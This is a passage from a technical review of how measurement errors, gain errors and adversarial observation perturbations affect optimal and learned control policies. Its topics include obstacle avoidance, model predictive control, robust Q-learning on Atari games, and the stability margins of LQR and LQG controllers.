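Here too, a growing bound allows a large effect but does not prove that one occurs. The theorem also assumes that the reward changes smoothly with the state. A cost that jumps from 0 to 1 when the car crosses a line violates this assumption, because near the line even a tiny gap can change the cost by a full unit.

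A second theorem in the same paper shows, by contrast, that nearby trajectories can separate exponentially while the probability distribution of their returns hardly changes. Rudd-Jones and colleagues illustrate this with the logistic map, a one-line formula that produces chaos. Two nearly equal starting values soon lead to unrelated sequences, but in the long run any given range of values appears as often in one sequence as in the other.

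A stable distribution has a stable average, so a chaotic walker could stay close to its expected cost under small errors, even though nobody could predict in which runs it would fall. This stability could help it meet a limit on average cost, but not a hard rule against falling, because a single fall breaks that rule.

The stability result needs some randomness in the system, such as motor noise, and Rudd-Jones and colleagues argue that practical systems usually have enough. In a fully observed system without noise, their condition for stability fails whenever γK exceeds 1. The 2024 experiments used deterministic simulations of this kind, so their exponents may overstate how much the average outcome of a noisy robot would change.

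Divergence can even be a sign of safety. *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification* (Nasir and Zenati, 2025) maps how fast neighbouring trajectories separate from each starting point. Nasir and Zenati expect a safe policy to produce strong separation next to obstacles. If two cars approach a rock, one slightly to its left and the other slightly to its right, they end up far apart because each steers clear of it. The exponent measures only how far apart the cars get, so it doesn't distinguish two safe cars from a pair in which one has hit the rock.

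Nasir and Zenati can bound the separation between trajectories where it is weak. If the exponent is at most σ throughout a region, a gap there grows by a factor of at most e^(σT) in T steps. With σ = 0.1, two trajectories must start within about 0.7 millimetres of each other for this bound to guarantee that they are within 10 centimetres after 50 steps.

Small errors in an approximate policy can grow large even when the dynamics are stable. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) examines policies that learn by copying an expert's recorded actions. It proves that in some smooth tasks with a stable expert and stable dynamics, the copy's error during use exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run. The result applies to every learning method that returns policies of a certain simple, smooth kind. It is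 a worst case over a family of constructed tasks, so it doesn't show that copies usually fail. Still, proving that the true optimum is stable would not prove the same of a network that only approximates it.

*GIFT*, a follow-up by Young and Pugeault (2026), traces much of the chaos to what the reward leaves out. The reward for making a simulated humanoid walk depends only on the height, angle and speed of its torso, so the limbs can move in any way that keeps the torso on track. To fix this, they take a trained policy, record its best run, and train it further with a reward for returning to that run whenever it strays. For the walking humanoid trained with SAC, this lowered the exponent from 0.19 to 0.003, while the task reward went from 920 to 940. An exponent of 0.003 is low enough for discounting at 0.99 to outweigh the growth.

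High reward and low amplification are thus compatible in that task, and the original policy's sensitivity did not increase its reward. The unstable version sometimes fell over, which suggests that it was not optimal. Young and Pugeault report a roughly tenfold drop in the exponent for both training methods they tried, but their figures support this only for SAC. With Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), the method underlying PPO-Lagrangian, the drops were smaller. For the walking two-legged robot, the exponent rose slightly, from 0.046 to 0.053, and the robot's reward fell from 961 to 904.

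## Where the optimal action changes abruptly

Unstable dynamics amplify a small error over many steps. But if a policy's action jumps from one extreme to the other between neighbouring states, an error of a millimetre can reverse the command immediately. Poor training can cause such jumps, but on many tasks the best policy has them too, and on some tasks no policy without them works from every starting point.

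### Left or right past an obstacle

Suppose a car moves forward at constant speed towards a barrier 2 metres wide and may pass it on either side. From the centre line, both routes require moving 1 metre sideways. If the car is 1 centimetre left of the centre line, the left route requires 99 centimetres and the right route 101, so the car should steer left. If it is 1 centimetre right of the centre line, it should steer right. The shorter route requires the same sideways movement from both positions, but the best steering command is the opposite.

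The same thing happens wherever an optimal policy picks the best of several options. Each option's value may vary smoothly with the state, but the choice flips where the two best options tie.

Making the policy smooth would cause some cars to hit the barrier. If the steering command varies smoothly with the car's position, the car's whole path varies continuously with its starting point. Cars that start far to the left pass the barrier on the left and cars that start far to the right pass it on the right, so a car that starts somewhere in between must hit it. *Stability and stabilization*, a survey of feedback control, gives the example of a dog that has to get round a block to reach a cat. It traces the obstruction to a theorem of the mathematician John Milnor, by which the starting points from which a smooth, stable rule leads to the target must form a region that can be smoothly deformed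 into the whole of ordinary space. A plane with an obstacle cut out of it has a hole, so it can't be deformed this way.

A vehicle that can stop may avoid a crash but still get stuck. In *Robust hybrid controllers for continuous-time systems with applications to obstacle avoidance*, Sanfelice, Messina and colleagues (2006) simulated a vehicle whose smooth steering rule always moves it downhill on an artificial landscape. The landscape is lowest at the target and rises steeply around a small round obstacle. Without noise, two test vehicles got past the obstacle and reached the target. But the landscape also has a saddle point, where it is flat and the rule produces no movement. With measurement noise designed to exploit this, a third vehicle moved to the saddle point instead of the target.

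### How small errors can hold the car on the line

With a policy that jumps, the car gets past the barrier from every starting point as long as the sensor is accurate. Suppose the car is 1 centimetre to the left of the line and the sensor shows it 1 centimetre to the right. The car steers right and crosses the line. If the sensor then errs the other way, the car steers left and crosses back. Errors of 2 centimetres, timed this way, can keep the car near the line until it hits the barrier.

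Sanfelice and colleagues prove this for any rule, continuous or not, that picks its action from the current measurement alone. They divide the state space according to which way the vehicle goes. If the vehicle starts within a distance ε of the dividing line, some sequence of measurement errors no larger than ε keeps it within ε of the line for as long as it remains in the region under study. In front of an obstacle, that region can be the area the vehicle must leave to avoid a crash. The result holds for every positive ε, so in the worst case the rule tolerates no measurement error.

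Errors that are independent and random do much less harm. Suppose the car moves sideways at 1 metre per second and each reading is off by up to 10 centimetres, with every value equally likely. At 1 centimetre to the left of the line, 55 percent of the readings are on the correct side, so on average the car drifts away from the line. The readings are right more often as it gets further away, so its distance from the line grows by a factor of about 2.7 every tenth of a second. A car that starts 1 millimetre from the line needs about half a second to get beyond the range of the errors. This delay causes a crash only if the car didn't have half a second to spare.

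Sanfelice and colleagues also assume that the controller reacts continuously. Real controllers read their sensors at intervals and hold each command until the next reading. If the car reads its position every tenth of a second, it moves 10 centimetres sideways between readings. To keep it near the line, the errors have to turn it back from at least 5 centimetres on one side or the other, so errors below 5 centimetres can't trap it. At a hundred readings per second, that threshold falls to 5 millimetres. Tuna, Sanfelice and colleagues state in *Hybrid MPC* that, in general, the noise that such sampled control can tolerate in obstacle avoidance necessarily shrinks to zero with the sampling interval. A faster controller is therefore more fragile here, because the car moves less between readings and a smaller error can turn it back.

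### Predictive control with no robustness at all

Model predictive control uses a model to find the best sequence of actions over a fixed number of future steps, subject to constraints. It carries out the first action, measures the new state and solves the problem again. The method is popular partly because it handles constraints directly, which also makes it a good test of whether optimising under constraints is fragile.

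*Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (Grimm, Messina and colleagues, 2003) presents controllers that steer a system to its target under nominal conditions, but arbitrarily small disturbances can keep the system away from the target forever. This can happen when the optimisation includes constraints on the state, or when the plan covers only a few steps and must end in a given set. Grimm, Tuna and colleagues (2004) treat the problem more fully in *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust*.

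A constraint can make the optimal action change abruptly after a small disturbance. For example, a car has to turn into a side street, and its tyres grip well enough for the turn at up to 30 kilometres per hour. The fastest plan reaches the corner at exactly 30, because arriving more slowly wastes time. Just before the corner, a gust raises the speed to 30.01, and it is too late to brake. Turning would now break the constraint, so the controller's new optimal plan is to drive round the block and try again. If the same gust returns on every lap, the car never makes the turn.

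The constraint is active in the optimal plan, so the car reaches the corner with no slack, and exceeding a speed of 30 adds a whole lap to the remaining travel time. A plan that reached the corner at 29 would have taken slightly longer but tolerated the gust.

The car never breaks its constraint. In Grimm and colleagues' examples, the disturbed system also stays strictly inside the region where the optimisation has a solution. The system fails to complete its task but doesn't become unsafe, although failing to arrive can itself be dangerous for an aircraft low on fuel.

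Grimm and colleagues also show that predictive control of a linear system with convex constraints always has some robustness. Convexity means that the average of two allowed plans is also allowed. This rules out choices like the one between turning left and turning right at the barrier, where the average of the two plans leads straight into the barrier. The result rules out only a complete lack of robustness. A linear program such as PILOT4 also has convex constraints, yet its optimal solution badly violates one of them when the data are off by 0.1 percent.

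For nonlinear systems, zero robustness requires both the control law and the value function to be discontinuous somewhere inside the feasible region. The value function gives the best achievable performance from each state, such as the shortest remaining travel time. In the barrier example, only the control law is discontinuous at the dividing line, as long as the car is far enough away to pass on either side. This is consistent with the calculation above, in which a car with a fixed sampling interval tolerates a small error.

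A controller can be robust even when its control law and value function are both discontinuous. *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC* (Allan, Bates and colleagues, 2016) gives an example, and its proof compares each new plan with the one before it. A small disturbance barely changes the cost of continuing with the old plan, and if that plan is still allowed, the new optimum can't be worse. So the controller keeps making progress, even if it switches to a completely different plan. Rawlings's lecture *Nonlinear model predictive control* (2025) also concludes that neither function needs to be continuous.

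The argument fails if a disturbance makes the old plan inadmissible, as the gust does at the corner. Allan and colleagues therefore replace hard limits on the state with heavy penalties for exceeding them. The car would then take the corner at 30.01 and incur a small penalty. This restores robust progress towards the target but no longer guarantees that the disturbed system respects the limit. Allan and colleagues consider that loss unavoidable, since no controller can guarantee that a hard state constraint will hold under every disturbance. A proof of robust stability may therefore not show that the system stays within its safety limits.

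### Letting the controller remember its choice

A driver who has started to pass on the left usually continues on the left, even if the right turns out to be a centimetre shorter. Engineers call this hysteresis. The controller stores its current choice and changes it only when the measurements clearly favour the alternative. A household thermostat works the same way, switching the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 so that it doesn't keep switching on and off around 20.

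Sanfelice and colleagues design such a controller for a robot arm that carries objects to either of two places 2 units apart. A memoryless rule sends the arm to whichever place is nearer, and arbitrarily small measurement errors can trap it midway. Their controller gives each place a score that grows with the square of the arm's distance from it. The controller may switch destinations only when the current one's score is at least 1.3 times the other's, and must switch when it is more than twice the other's. After a switch, it can't switch again until the arm moves some distance or the measurement is off by that much. With these settings, the arm tolerates errors of about 0.1.

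The designers of that arm already had a good control law for each destination, whereas a learned policy has to discover its routes. *Hysteresis-Based RL* (De Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw, 2022) tests two standard learning methods on tasks with a dividing line. In the first task, PPO learned to move a point round a circle to a target on the right-hand side. The reward depends only on the angle to the target, so both directions are equally good from the point directly opposite. In the second, a Deep Q-Network (DQN), which estimates the value of each available action and picks the highest, learned to steer a vehicle past an obstacle.

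Both policies worked from most starting points. With measurement noise of 0.1, the point on the circle reached the target when it started well to either side of the dividing point. When it started exactly opposite the target, it was still near where it started after 4 seconds. The vehicle passed the obstacle when it started 0.15 to the left or right of the centre line, but it crashed when it started on the line.

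The noise in the circle task may have been unusually harmful. By the same calculation as for the car, if the policy had pushed the point at its full speed of 1 radian per second, independent random errors of 0.1 would have delayed it by about half a second. The point instead stayed put for 4 seconds, which suggests that the errors kept pointing the wrong way or that the network pushed only weakly near the dividing point.

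De Priester and colleagues' remedy, HyRL, uses the trained policy to locate the dividing line. It then extends the region on each side across the line, so that the two regions overlap, and trains a separate policy for each. To find how far each region extends, it runs the system backwards in time from points near the line. While the vehicle is in the overlap, it keeps using its current policy. The overlap must be wider than the expected noise. On the circle, it spans 0.26π, or about 0.8 radians, compared with noise of 0.1. In the obstacle task, the tests show an overlap of at least 0.11, only slightly more than the noise.

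With the same noise signals, HyRL moved the point to its target and steered the vehicle past the obstacle from every tested starting point. The extra training should be no more demanding than the original, according to de Priester and colleagues, because each new policy starts from the old one and no longer has to learn an abrupt reversal. The evidence comes from two simulated tasks with one or two coordinates, where a program can find the dividing line. A walking robot may have many such boundaries in a state space of dozens of dimensions, where they would be much harder to find. *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (2021) proves that a controller using the same idea, hysteresis, can steer a point past obstacles to its target in any number of dimensions, but that controller relies on known geometry instead of learning.

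Memory has no value under nominal conditions, because the correct current state contains all the information the controller needs. It slightly reduces reward, since a car that has committed to the left sometimes takes a route a few centimetres too long. Optimising only for nominal reward therefore doesn't favour the hysteretic policy, and a designer who searches only among memoryless policies can't find it.

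### The case that the optimum is robust

By contrast, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argue that the true optimum of an ordinary reinforcement learning task is robust and that only learned approximations of it are fragile. They start from the observation that slightly altering a video-game image may fool a trained network but does not change the best move.

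Li and colleagues use the optimal action-value function Q*(s, a), the expected discounted reward of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The optimal policy takes the action with the highest value. Their consistency assumption is that, for every state s, all states within the perturbation radius ε of s have the same set of best actions as s.

If every possible reading has the same best actions as the true state, the ordinary optimal policy chooses a best action whatever the error. Under attack, it therefore still earns the highest reward return that any policy can earn without one. No policy can do better under attack, so it is also the best policy in the worst case. Zhang and colleagues had shown that without such an assumption, there may be no policy that is best against the worst errors in every state.

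This doesn't contradict the fragility proof of Liu and colleagues. Their maximum-reward attack raises the cost return only if some reading within the radius makes the policy earn more reward. No such reading exists where every reading within the radius leaves the action unchanged.

One can also make a case for the robustness of the optimum without the consistency assumption. Near a line where two actions tie, choosing the wrong one costs little because both are almost equally good. Suppose that an action which is best at the reading falls short of the best action at the true state by at most g times the distance between the two. Each wrong choice then loses at most gε in value, and over a whole run the reward return falls by at most

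$$\frac{g\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

This is a standard calculation, not one of Li and colleagues' theorems. If g is 1 unit of reward per metre, the error is 1 centimetre and γ is 0.99, the loss is at most 1 unit. The bound applies only when the loss from a wrong action grows gradually with distance. That condition fails just in front of the barrier, because one wrong command at the last point where a car can still get past leads to a crash.

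### Average error and maximum error

Trained networks can fail even when the optimum is robust. Li and colleagues attribute this to how training measures error. A DQN learns an approximation Q of the optimal values. Standard training makes the average error in Q small (a small L1 error), but the error can still be large in a few places. A small L-infinity error rules this out, because the L-infinity error is the largest error anywhere.

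Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and sensor errors can reach 0.01. Let Q be right except in 50 narrow spikes, spaced 0.02 apart, where it ranks the wrong action first. If each spike is 0.00001 wide and Q is off by 1 inside it, Q's average error is 0.0005. The spikes cover only 0.05 percent of the states, so the policy performs almost perfectly when its readings are correct. But every state is within 0.01 of a spike, so an attacker can always find a reading that makes the policy choose wrongly.

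Li and colleagues prove that this can happen however small the average error is. They construct a task in which, for any δ above zero, some Q has an L1 error of at most δ and chooses wrongly in only a small share of states, roughly proportional to δ. With that Q, almost every state still has a harmful reading within ε. The same holds for every Lp error with finite p, including L2. But if the L-infinity error is at most δ, and δ is small enough, the states with a harmful reading have a total size of only 2ε plus a term proportional to δ.

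A small maximum error helps because it can't reorder two actions whose values are far apart. If the best action is worth 10 and the second best 8, an error below 1 in each value leaves the order unchanged. The error can change which action ranks first only in states where the values are nearly tied.

The theorem shows that bad approximations with a small average error exist, but not that training produces them. Q* is unknown, so training uses the Bellman error instead of the distance to Q*. The Bellman error is the difference between an action's estimated value and the sum of its reward and the discounted value of what follows. The largest error in Q is at most the largest Bellman error divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, a Bellman error of 0.01 everywhere still allows values to be off by 1, which could reorder many actions.

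To test their explanation, Li and colleagues built CAR-DQN, which trains on an approximation of the largest Bellman error. They compared it with DQNs trained on L1 and L2 errors in four Atari games. They attacked the agents with projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches for a harmful change to the image and may alter each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range. The table shows average scores without and with the attack.

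| Game | L1: no attack / attack | L2: no attack / attack | CAR-DQN: no attack / attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 / −21.0 | 21.0 / −21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9 / 0.0 | 21.8 / 21.7 | 33.3 / 33.2 |
| BankHeist | 1,325.5 / 27.0 | 1,314.5 / 18.5 | 1,356.0 / 1,356.5 |
| RoadRunner | 43,795 / 0 | 30,620 / 0 | 49,500 / 48,230 |

A change of one brightness level turns a perfect Pong player into one that loses every point, while CAR-DQN's score barely drops in any of the games. Without the attack, CAR-DQN also scores at least as well as the L1 network, except in Freeway, where it scores slightly lower. So on these games, robustness does not have to reduce nominal reward. The L2 network in Freeway is an exception because the attack hardly affects it, though it plays much worse than the others even without the attack.

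However, this comparison changes two things at once. CAR-DQN gives more weight to the samples with the largest errors, and it also trains on the worst image it finds within the attack radius of each sample. Li and colleagues ran another experiment that weighted all samples equally but kept the search for the worst image. The RoadRunner network then scored 40,890 without the attack and 36,760 with it, and in the other three games the attack lowered the score by at most 2 percent. Most of the protection therefore comes from the search. This result still fits the spike explanation, because the search finds spikes near the training images, but it suggests that the maximum over all states matters less than the theory implies.

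Other robust training methods, which don't rely on the consistency assumption, do about as well in some games. In BankHeist, one of them, RADIAL-DQN, scored 1,341.8 both with and without the attack. The results support the claim that a good player of these games can be robust, but they are weaker evidence that the consistency assumption is the reason.

In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to methods such as PPO that train a policy directly. Here the error is the divergence between two probability distributions over actions, and they again argue that training should limit its maximum over states instead of its average. They test the approach on simulated robots and Atari games. The theory still assumes a finite set of actions, but a robot's motors allow a continuous range. If a car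 can steer at any angle, the best angle usually differs slightly between neighbouring positions, so the consistency assumption fails almost everywhere, though most of these differences are small and harmless.

### When can a small error leave the best action unchanged?

The consistency assumption is much stronger than it looks, because it implies that two states have the same best actions, however far apart they are, if a chain of other states connects them with each link no longer than ε. Each state in the chain has the same best actions as the next, so the first and last states do too. This is an inference from the assumption's definition, not one of Li and colleagues' theorems.

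In a connected state space, which has no gaps, such a chain joins every pair of states. The set of states that chains from a given state can reach includes everything within ε of it, so a gap of at least ε would separate this set from any states left over. The assumption therefore forces the same set of actions to be optimal everywhere, even if ε is tiny. For example, a car's possible positions on a road form a connected space. If the assumption held there, some steering command would be best at every position, and the car could steer optimally without sensing where it was. The theorem remains true, but among tasks with connected state spaces, it covers only those in which the policy doesn't need sensors.

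In Pong, by contrast, the player sees images, and when the ball moves by one pixel, some pixels usually change by much more than one brightness level. The images that the game can produce are therefore widely separated, and no chain of tiny steps leads from one to another. If every two of them differ by more than 2ε in some pixel, a disturbed image has at most one real game image within ε. An ideal player could identify that image and play as if it had not been disturbed.

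In the Atari games, the attack doesn't hide any information about the true state. The network fails because it responds badly to images that the game never produces, and better training can fix that. But when a car's position sensor is off by 10 centimetres, the wrong reading is also a possible position, so training can't enable the car to work out its true position from that reading alone. The car would need a second sensor, a memory of earlier readings or a policy that is safe in both positions.

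Li and colleagues argue that the assumption fails in very few states. They prove that, apart from a negligible set of points where Q* jumps, every inconsistent state is within ε of a state where several actions tie for best. They conclude that the inconsistent states have a total volume of around ε^d, where d is the dimension of the state space. This is correct if the ties are isolated points, since a ball of radius ε has a volume proportional to ε^d.

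But the states where two actions tie usually form a line or a surface. Suppose the state space is a square with sides of length 1, and a straight line parallel to one side separates the states where left is best from those where right is best. With ε = 0.05, every state within 0.05 of the line is inconsistent. These states form a strip of width 0.1 and area 0.1, whereas Li and colleagues' estimate would be on the order of 0.05², or 0.0025. In a ten-dimensional cube cut in half this way, the strip still has a volume of 0.1, but the estimate shrinks to the order of 0.05¹⁰, or about one ten-trillionth.

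Their theorem on maximum error is consistent with this. As the error δ in Q shrinks to zero, the states with a harmful reading still have a total size of 2ε. Even the exact optimum of that task therefore has a strip where a small error changes the best action. In one dimension, ε^d equals ε, so the difference between the two estimates doesn't appear.

### How often a constrained policy is in the strip

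The size of the strip matters less than how often the policy enters it and what happens there. Each correct reading moves the car further from the dividing line in front of a barrier, so mostly the cars that start near the line are at risk. In de Priester and colleagues' obstacle task, the area is 3 units wide and the noise reaches 0.1. If cars started at random across the full width, about 7 percent would start in the strip. An expected-cost limit may allow the resulting crashes if they are rare enough, but a hard rule doesn't.

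A safety limit tends to create another kind of boundary, one that the optimal policy steers toward. Suppose a car earns more reward the faster it goes and incurs a unit of cost for each step above the speed limit. Apart from the few steps of speeding that the cost limit allows, the best policy accelerates below the speed limit and brakes above it. This brings the car to the speed at which the best action changes and keeps it there for most of the run. If the speedometer reads half a kilometre per hour too low, the car settles half a kilometre per hour above the speed limit. Speeding for a whole run far exceeds the cost limit, as it does in the car task of Liu and colleagues. The speedometer error changes the car's action only within that half-kilometre-per-hour strip, which is a tiny part of all possible speeds, but the car spends almost its whole run there.

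For this kind of boundary, a margin in the set speed is enough. If the car aims for half a kilometre per hour below the limit, the faulty speedometer no longer makes it exceed the limit, and it loses very little reward. Hysteresis would not correct this constant error, since the car isn't switching back and forth between two routes.

An engineer could measure how often a policy is at risk by recording its runs and checking, at each step, whether any reading within ε of the recorded one would change the action. Li and colleagues report a related figure, the share of video frames in which a bound guarantees that the network's action can't change. For the CAR-DQN networks in the table, it ranges from 94.7 percent in RoadRunner to 98.5 percent in Pong. The action may also be stable in some of the remaining frames, because the bound is conservative. These figures are for networks trained to be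 stable, in games without a cost limit.

Li and colleagues' theorem doesn't include a cost limit either, but part of its reasoning carries over. If a constrained-optimal policy chooses its actions with the same probabilities at every reading within ε of the true state, reading errors of up to ε change neither its reward return nor its cost return, so it stays within the limit even without slack. But in a connected state space, by the same chain argument, such a policy must choose its actions with the same probabilities everywhere. The car on rails follows such a policy when it picks the fast speed at random in 5 percent of its steps.

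Where the optimal action changes abruptly, a cost limit can make it harmful to confuse two tied actions. Under a limit, the optimal policy compares actions by reward minus λ times cost, and two actions can tie on that score with very different costs. If there were no limit, tied actions would lead to the same reward return, so confusing them would do no harm. In the earlier example with λ = 4, the cautious and the tempting policy tie, although their cost returns are 1 and 11. Suppose a fork at the start of each run decides between them, and the optimal policy takes the tempting road in 40 percent of runs, depending on a small difference in the car's starting position. A sensor error that always sends the car down the tempting road leaves the score unchanged but raises the cost return from 5 to 11, more than twice the limit.

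## Stability margins of optimal linear controllers

An optimal policy can be fragile even if its actions change continuously and its task has no safety limit. The clearest cases come from linear control, where engineers can calculate the optimal controller exactly, so poor training can't be the cause of any fragility.

### Gain margin and phase margin

In linear-quadratic control, the state x changes at a rate that depends linearly on the state itself and on the command u. The cost grows with the square of any deviation from the target state and with the square of the command:

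$$\dot x = Ax+Bu,\qquad \text{cost}=\int_0^\infty\big(x^{\top}Qx+u^{\top}Ru\big)\,dt.$$

The matrices A and B describe the system, and Q and R set how heavily deviations and commands are penalized. The reward is the negative of this cost, with no separate safety cost or limit. If the controller measures the whole state, the optimal policy is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), u = −Kx, where K is a fixed matrix.

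In an unstable loop, deviations grow instead of shrinking, so the state eventually breaks any limit placed on it. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the command can be multiplied without making the loop unstable. For example, a worn motor that delivers 90 percent of the commanded torque multiplies the gain by 0.9. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees of a cycle, that the loop can have before it becomes unstable. Slow sensors and slow computation add lag.

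Kashyap and Lessard (2023), in *Guaranteed Stability Margins for Decentralized Linear Quadratic Regulators*, describe the classical guarantee for LQR. With one control input, the loop stays stable if the gain is multiplied by any factor above one half, or if the phase lag grows by less than 60 degrees. Safonov and Athans extended the guarantee to several inputs in 1977.

The guarantee has a geometric explanation. Suppose an engineer opens the loop and sends a sine wave through it. The wave comes back with a different size and phase, and these two changes define a point in a plane. If that point is −1, the wave sustains itself once the loop is closed, and the system is on the edge of instability. An optimal controller keeps the point at least 1 away from −1 at every frequency. Halving the gain can therefore move a point from −2 to −1, but raising the gain can't move any point there. Extra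 lag rotates the points around zero. A point that is 1 away from zero and at least 1 away from −1 must rotate at least 60 degrees to reach −1.

Kashyap and Lessard say the guarantee is generally weaker for controllers that act at discrete time steps. They also point to optimally controlled systems with several inputs that become unstable after an arbitrarily small change to one input. This can happen when the cost function makes the penalty on one input depend on another.

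### Doyle's counterexample

Most controllers can't measure the whole state. In the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, random disturbances act on the system and the controller receives only partial, noisy measurements. The optimal controller includes a Kalman filter, which estimates the state by running a model of the system and correcting it with each measurement. The controller multiplies this estimate by the same matrix K as before. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that this combination, unlike LQR, has no guaranteed stability margins, even though both parts are optimal.

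Doyle's example has two state variables, and its only sensor measures the first:

$$\dot x_1=x_1+x_2+n,\qquad \dot x_2=x_2+u+n,\qquad y=x_1+v.$$

The disturbance n has intensity w and the sensor noise v has intensity 1. The cost is the long-run average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². Without control, deviations grow exponentially.

If the controller measures both variables, the optimal command is −f(x₁ + x₂), where f = 2 + √(4 + q). With one sensor, the optimal filter compares the reading with its prediction and corrects both estimates by d times the difference, where d = 2 + √(4 + w). Now suppose the actuator delivers m times the command. With both variables measured, the loop is stable for every m above 2/f. With the filter, stability requires

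$$m<1+\frac{1}{fd},$$

and m also has a lower limit close to 1. The table shows the gain changes that each controller tolerates when q and w are equal.

| q and w | Largest rise, one sensor and filter | Largest fall, one sensor and filter | Largest fall, both variables measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0% | 8.6% | 65% |
| 100 | 0.67% | 6.2% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 0.09% | 2.7% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.95% | 98% |

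If both variables are measured, the loop tolerates any rise in gain. A designer raises q to get tighter control and w to account for stronger disturbances. When the variables are not both measured, either change increases fd, the denominator of the margin, so a design meant to be more cautious tolerates a smaller rise in gain.

The filter removes the guarantee because it calculates the effect of each command from the actuator's nominal strength. If the actuator matches the model, the estimation error shrinks at its own rate whatever the controller does. If the actuator is slightly too strong, every command adds an estimation error proportional to m − 1. The controller then responds to the wrong estimate with another command, which adds more error. A controller that measures both variables doesn't have this loop because it needs no estimate.

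A constant offset in x₁ shows why the limit is so close to 1. To hold x₁ at a constant value, the actuator's output must equal that value. If the reading stays at y, the optimal controller settles on a command of fd/(fd + 1) times y, which is 0.9991y when q and w are both 1,000. An actuator that is 0.09 percent too strong makes up the difference, so the offset persists. If the actuator is any stronger, the offset grows. The objective does little to prevent this because the cost depends only on the command and on the sum of x₁ and x₂, which is zero when x₁ is constant.

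The designer's noise model matters just as much. If the disturbance enters only the equation for x₂, where the command also acts, and q and w stay at 1,000, the optimal filter gives a loop that tolerates a gain rise of about 9 percent, a hundred times as much as before. In loop transfer recovery, a standard repair for LQG controllers, the designer builds the filter for noise that enters this way.

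Doyle's example therefore proves that optimality doesn't guarantee any margin, but not that most LQG controllers are fragile. Ursu and Toader accept that the guarantee is lost but argue that this doesn't compromise the whole theory. An engineer can calculate a linear loop's margins before using it and, if they are too small, change the weights or the noise model.

### What reinforcement learning finds on this system

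In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) discretized Doyle's system with a time step of 0.1 and set q and w to 1,000. The optimal controller for this version keeps the loop stable for gain factors between 0.9802 and 1.0007, so raising the gain by less than 0.1 percent can make it unstable. The phase margin is 0.070 degrees. Discretization explains little of this fragility, because when both variables are measured, the optimal gains they list keep the loop stable for factors from about 0.19 to 1.35.

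Venkataraman and Seiler then searched for a policy without giving the search the system's equations. The policy had four adjustable coefficients and a small memory. The search started from 30,000 random settings and took 100 steps from each, following the slope of the reward upward. To save computing time, they calculated the reward and its slope exactly instead of estimating them from simulated runs, so the experiment leaves out the sampling errors of ordinary reinforcement learning.

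The best policy had a cost about 8 percent above the optimum and was stable for gain factors between 0.9633 and 1.0109. It was also fragile, but it tolerated a gain increase about 15 times as large as the optimal policy did. The learned approximation was therefore more robust than the optimum, the opposite of what Li and colleagues found in Atari games.

Adding more random disturbance during training doesn't remedy the small margins here. Venkataraman and Seiler note that the optimum's margins shrink as the disturbance grows, as the table shows for the continuous version. Unlike a gain error, which changes the feedback loop itself, a disturbance acts on the system from outside the loop.

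So they instead varied the gain during training, multiplying the policy's commands by a random factor drawn from a range of up to 40 percent either side of 1, and maximised the average reward over these factors. Across 20 repetitions at each setting, a wider range gave larger margins and a higher nominal cost. The designer can therefore choose how much performance to give up, but the method doesn't guarantee a particular margin.

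A second test used a simplified model of a flexible aircraft, with policies too simple to represent the exact optimum. Twenty-five searches without gain variation found policies with costs 4 to 18 percent above the optimum. Some tolerated gain changes of only about 1 percent, while others tolerated about 30 percent. A policy's nominal cost is therefore a poor predictor of its margin, and an engineer has to measure the margin separately.

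In *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*, Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019) tuned four feedback gains for a motorised arm that balances a small pendulum upright. They tuned the gains in simulation, either for reward alone or for reward and a stability margin together. They estimated the gain margin by scaling the commands down until the pendulum stopped balancing, and the delay margin by delaying the measurements instead. They trained five controllers with each tuning method and ran each controller five times on the real machine.

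| Trained for | Failures in the standard test | Failures with 2 grams added to the pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 80% | 100% |
| Reward and delay margin | 32% | 84% |
| Reward and gain margin | 0% | 0% |

Even the standard test includes a perturbation, because the real pendulum differs from the simulated one. The controllers trained for gain margin also received the most reward on the real pendulum, despite receiving less in simulation. With only five controllers per method, the exact failure rates are uncertain.

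Turchetta and colleagues also trained two controllers directly on the machine, one for reward alone and one for gain margin. The reward-only controller balanced the pendulum with 5 extra grams but failed every run with 9, while the other balanced it with both weights. With 5 extra grams and noise in the motor and sensors, both controllers kept the pendulum up, and the reward-only controller earned more reward. Training on the real system removed the mismatch with the simulator, which removed much of the need for a margin.

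### Offsets stay bounded, gain errors may not

The observation perturbations defined earlier add a bounded error to each reading. These errors can't destabilise a stable linear loop, and they push the state off course by at most a fixed multiple of the largest error. But a gain change multiplies a signal inside the loop, so it can change whether deviations shrink.

A stable loop can still settle much too far from its target. In the continuous version of Doyle's system with q and w at 1,000, if the sensor always reads b too high, the loop stays stable but x₁ comes to rest about 1,135 × b from its target. If x₁ is a position, an offset of 1 millimetre moves the system by more than a metre. When both variables are measured, the same offset in the first sensor moves it by only 34 millimetres. The optimal filter's model includes random sensor noise that averages to zero, but not a constant offset.

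Conversely, an unstable loop may take a long time to break a limit. If the actuator is 0.1 percent too strong, which is just past the margin, a deviation doubles about every 340 units of time. At 1 percent it doubles about every 10 units, and with no control it doubles in less than one. On a short run, the 1-millimetre offset could do far more damage than the 0.1 percent gain error. A designer therefore can't use the gain margin in place of calculating the cost return over the relevant run.

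LQR's guarantee doesn't cover a gain error in a single sensor. In Doyle's system with both variables measured, a sensor for x₂ that reads just over 3 percent too high makes the optimal loop unstable. The guarantee covers gain errors in the command, which scale the effect of both readings equally, but an error in one reading changes the balance between them. For a bounded state, a 3 percent scale error is also a bounded observation error, but its size grows with the state.

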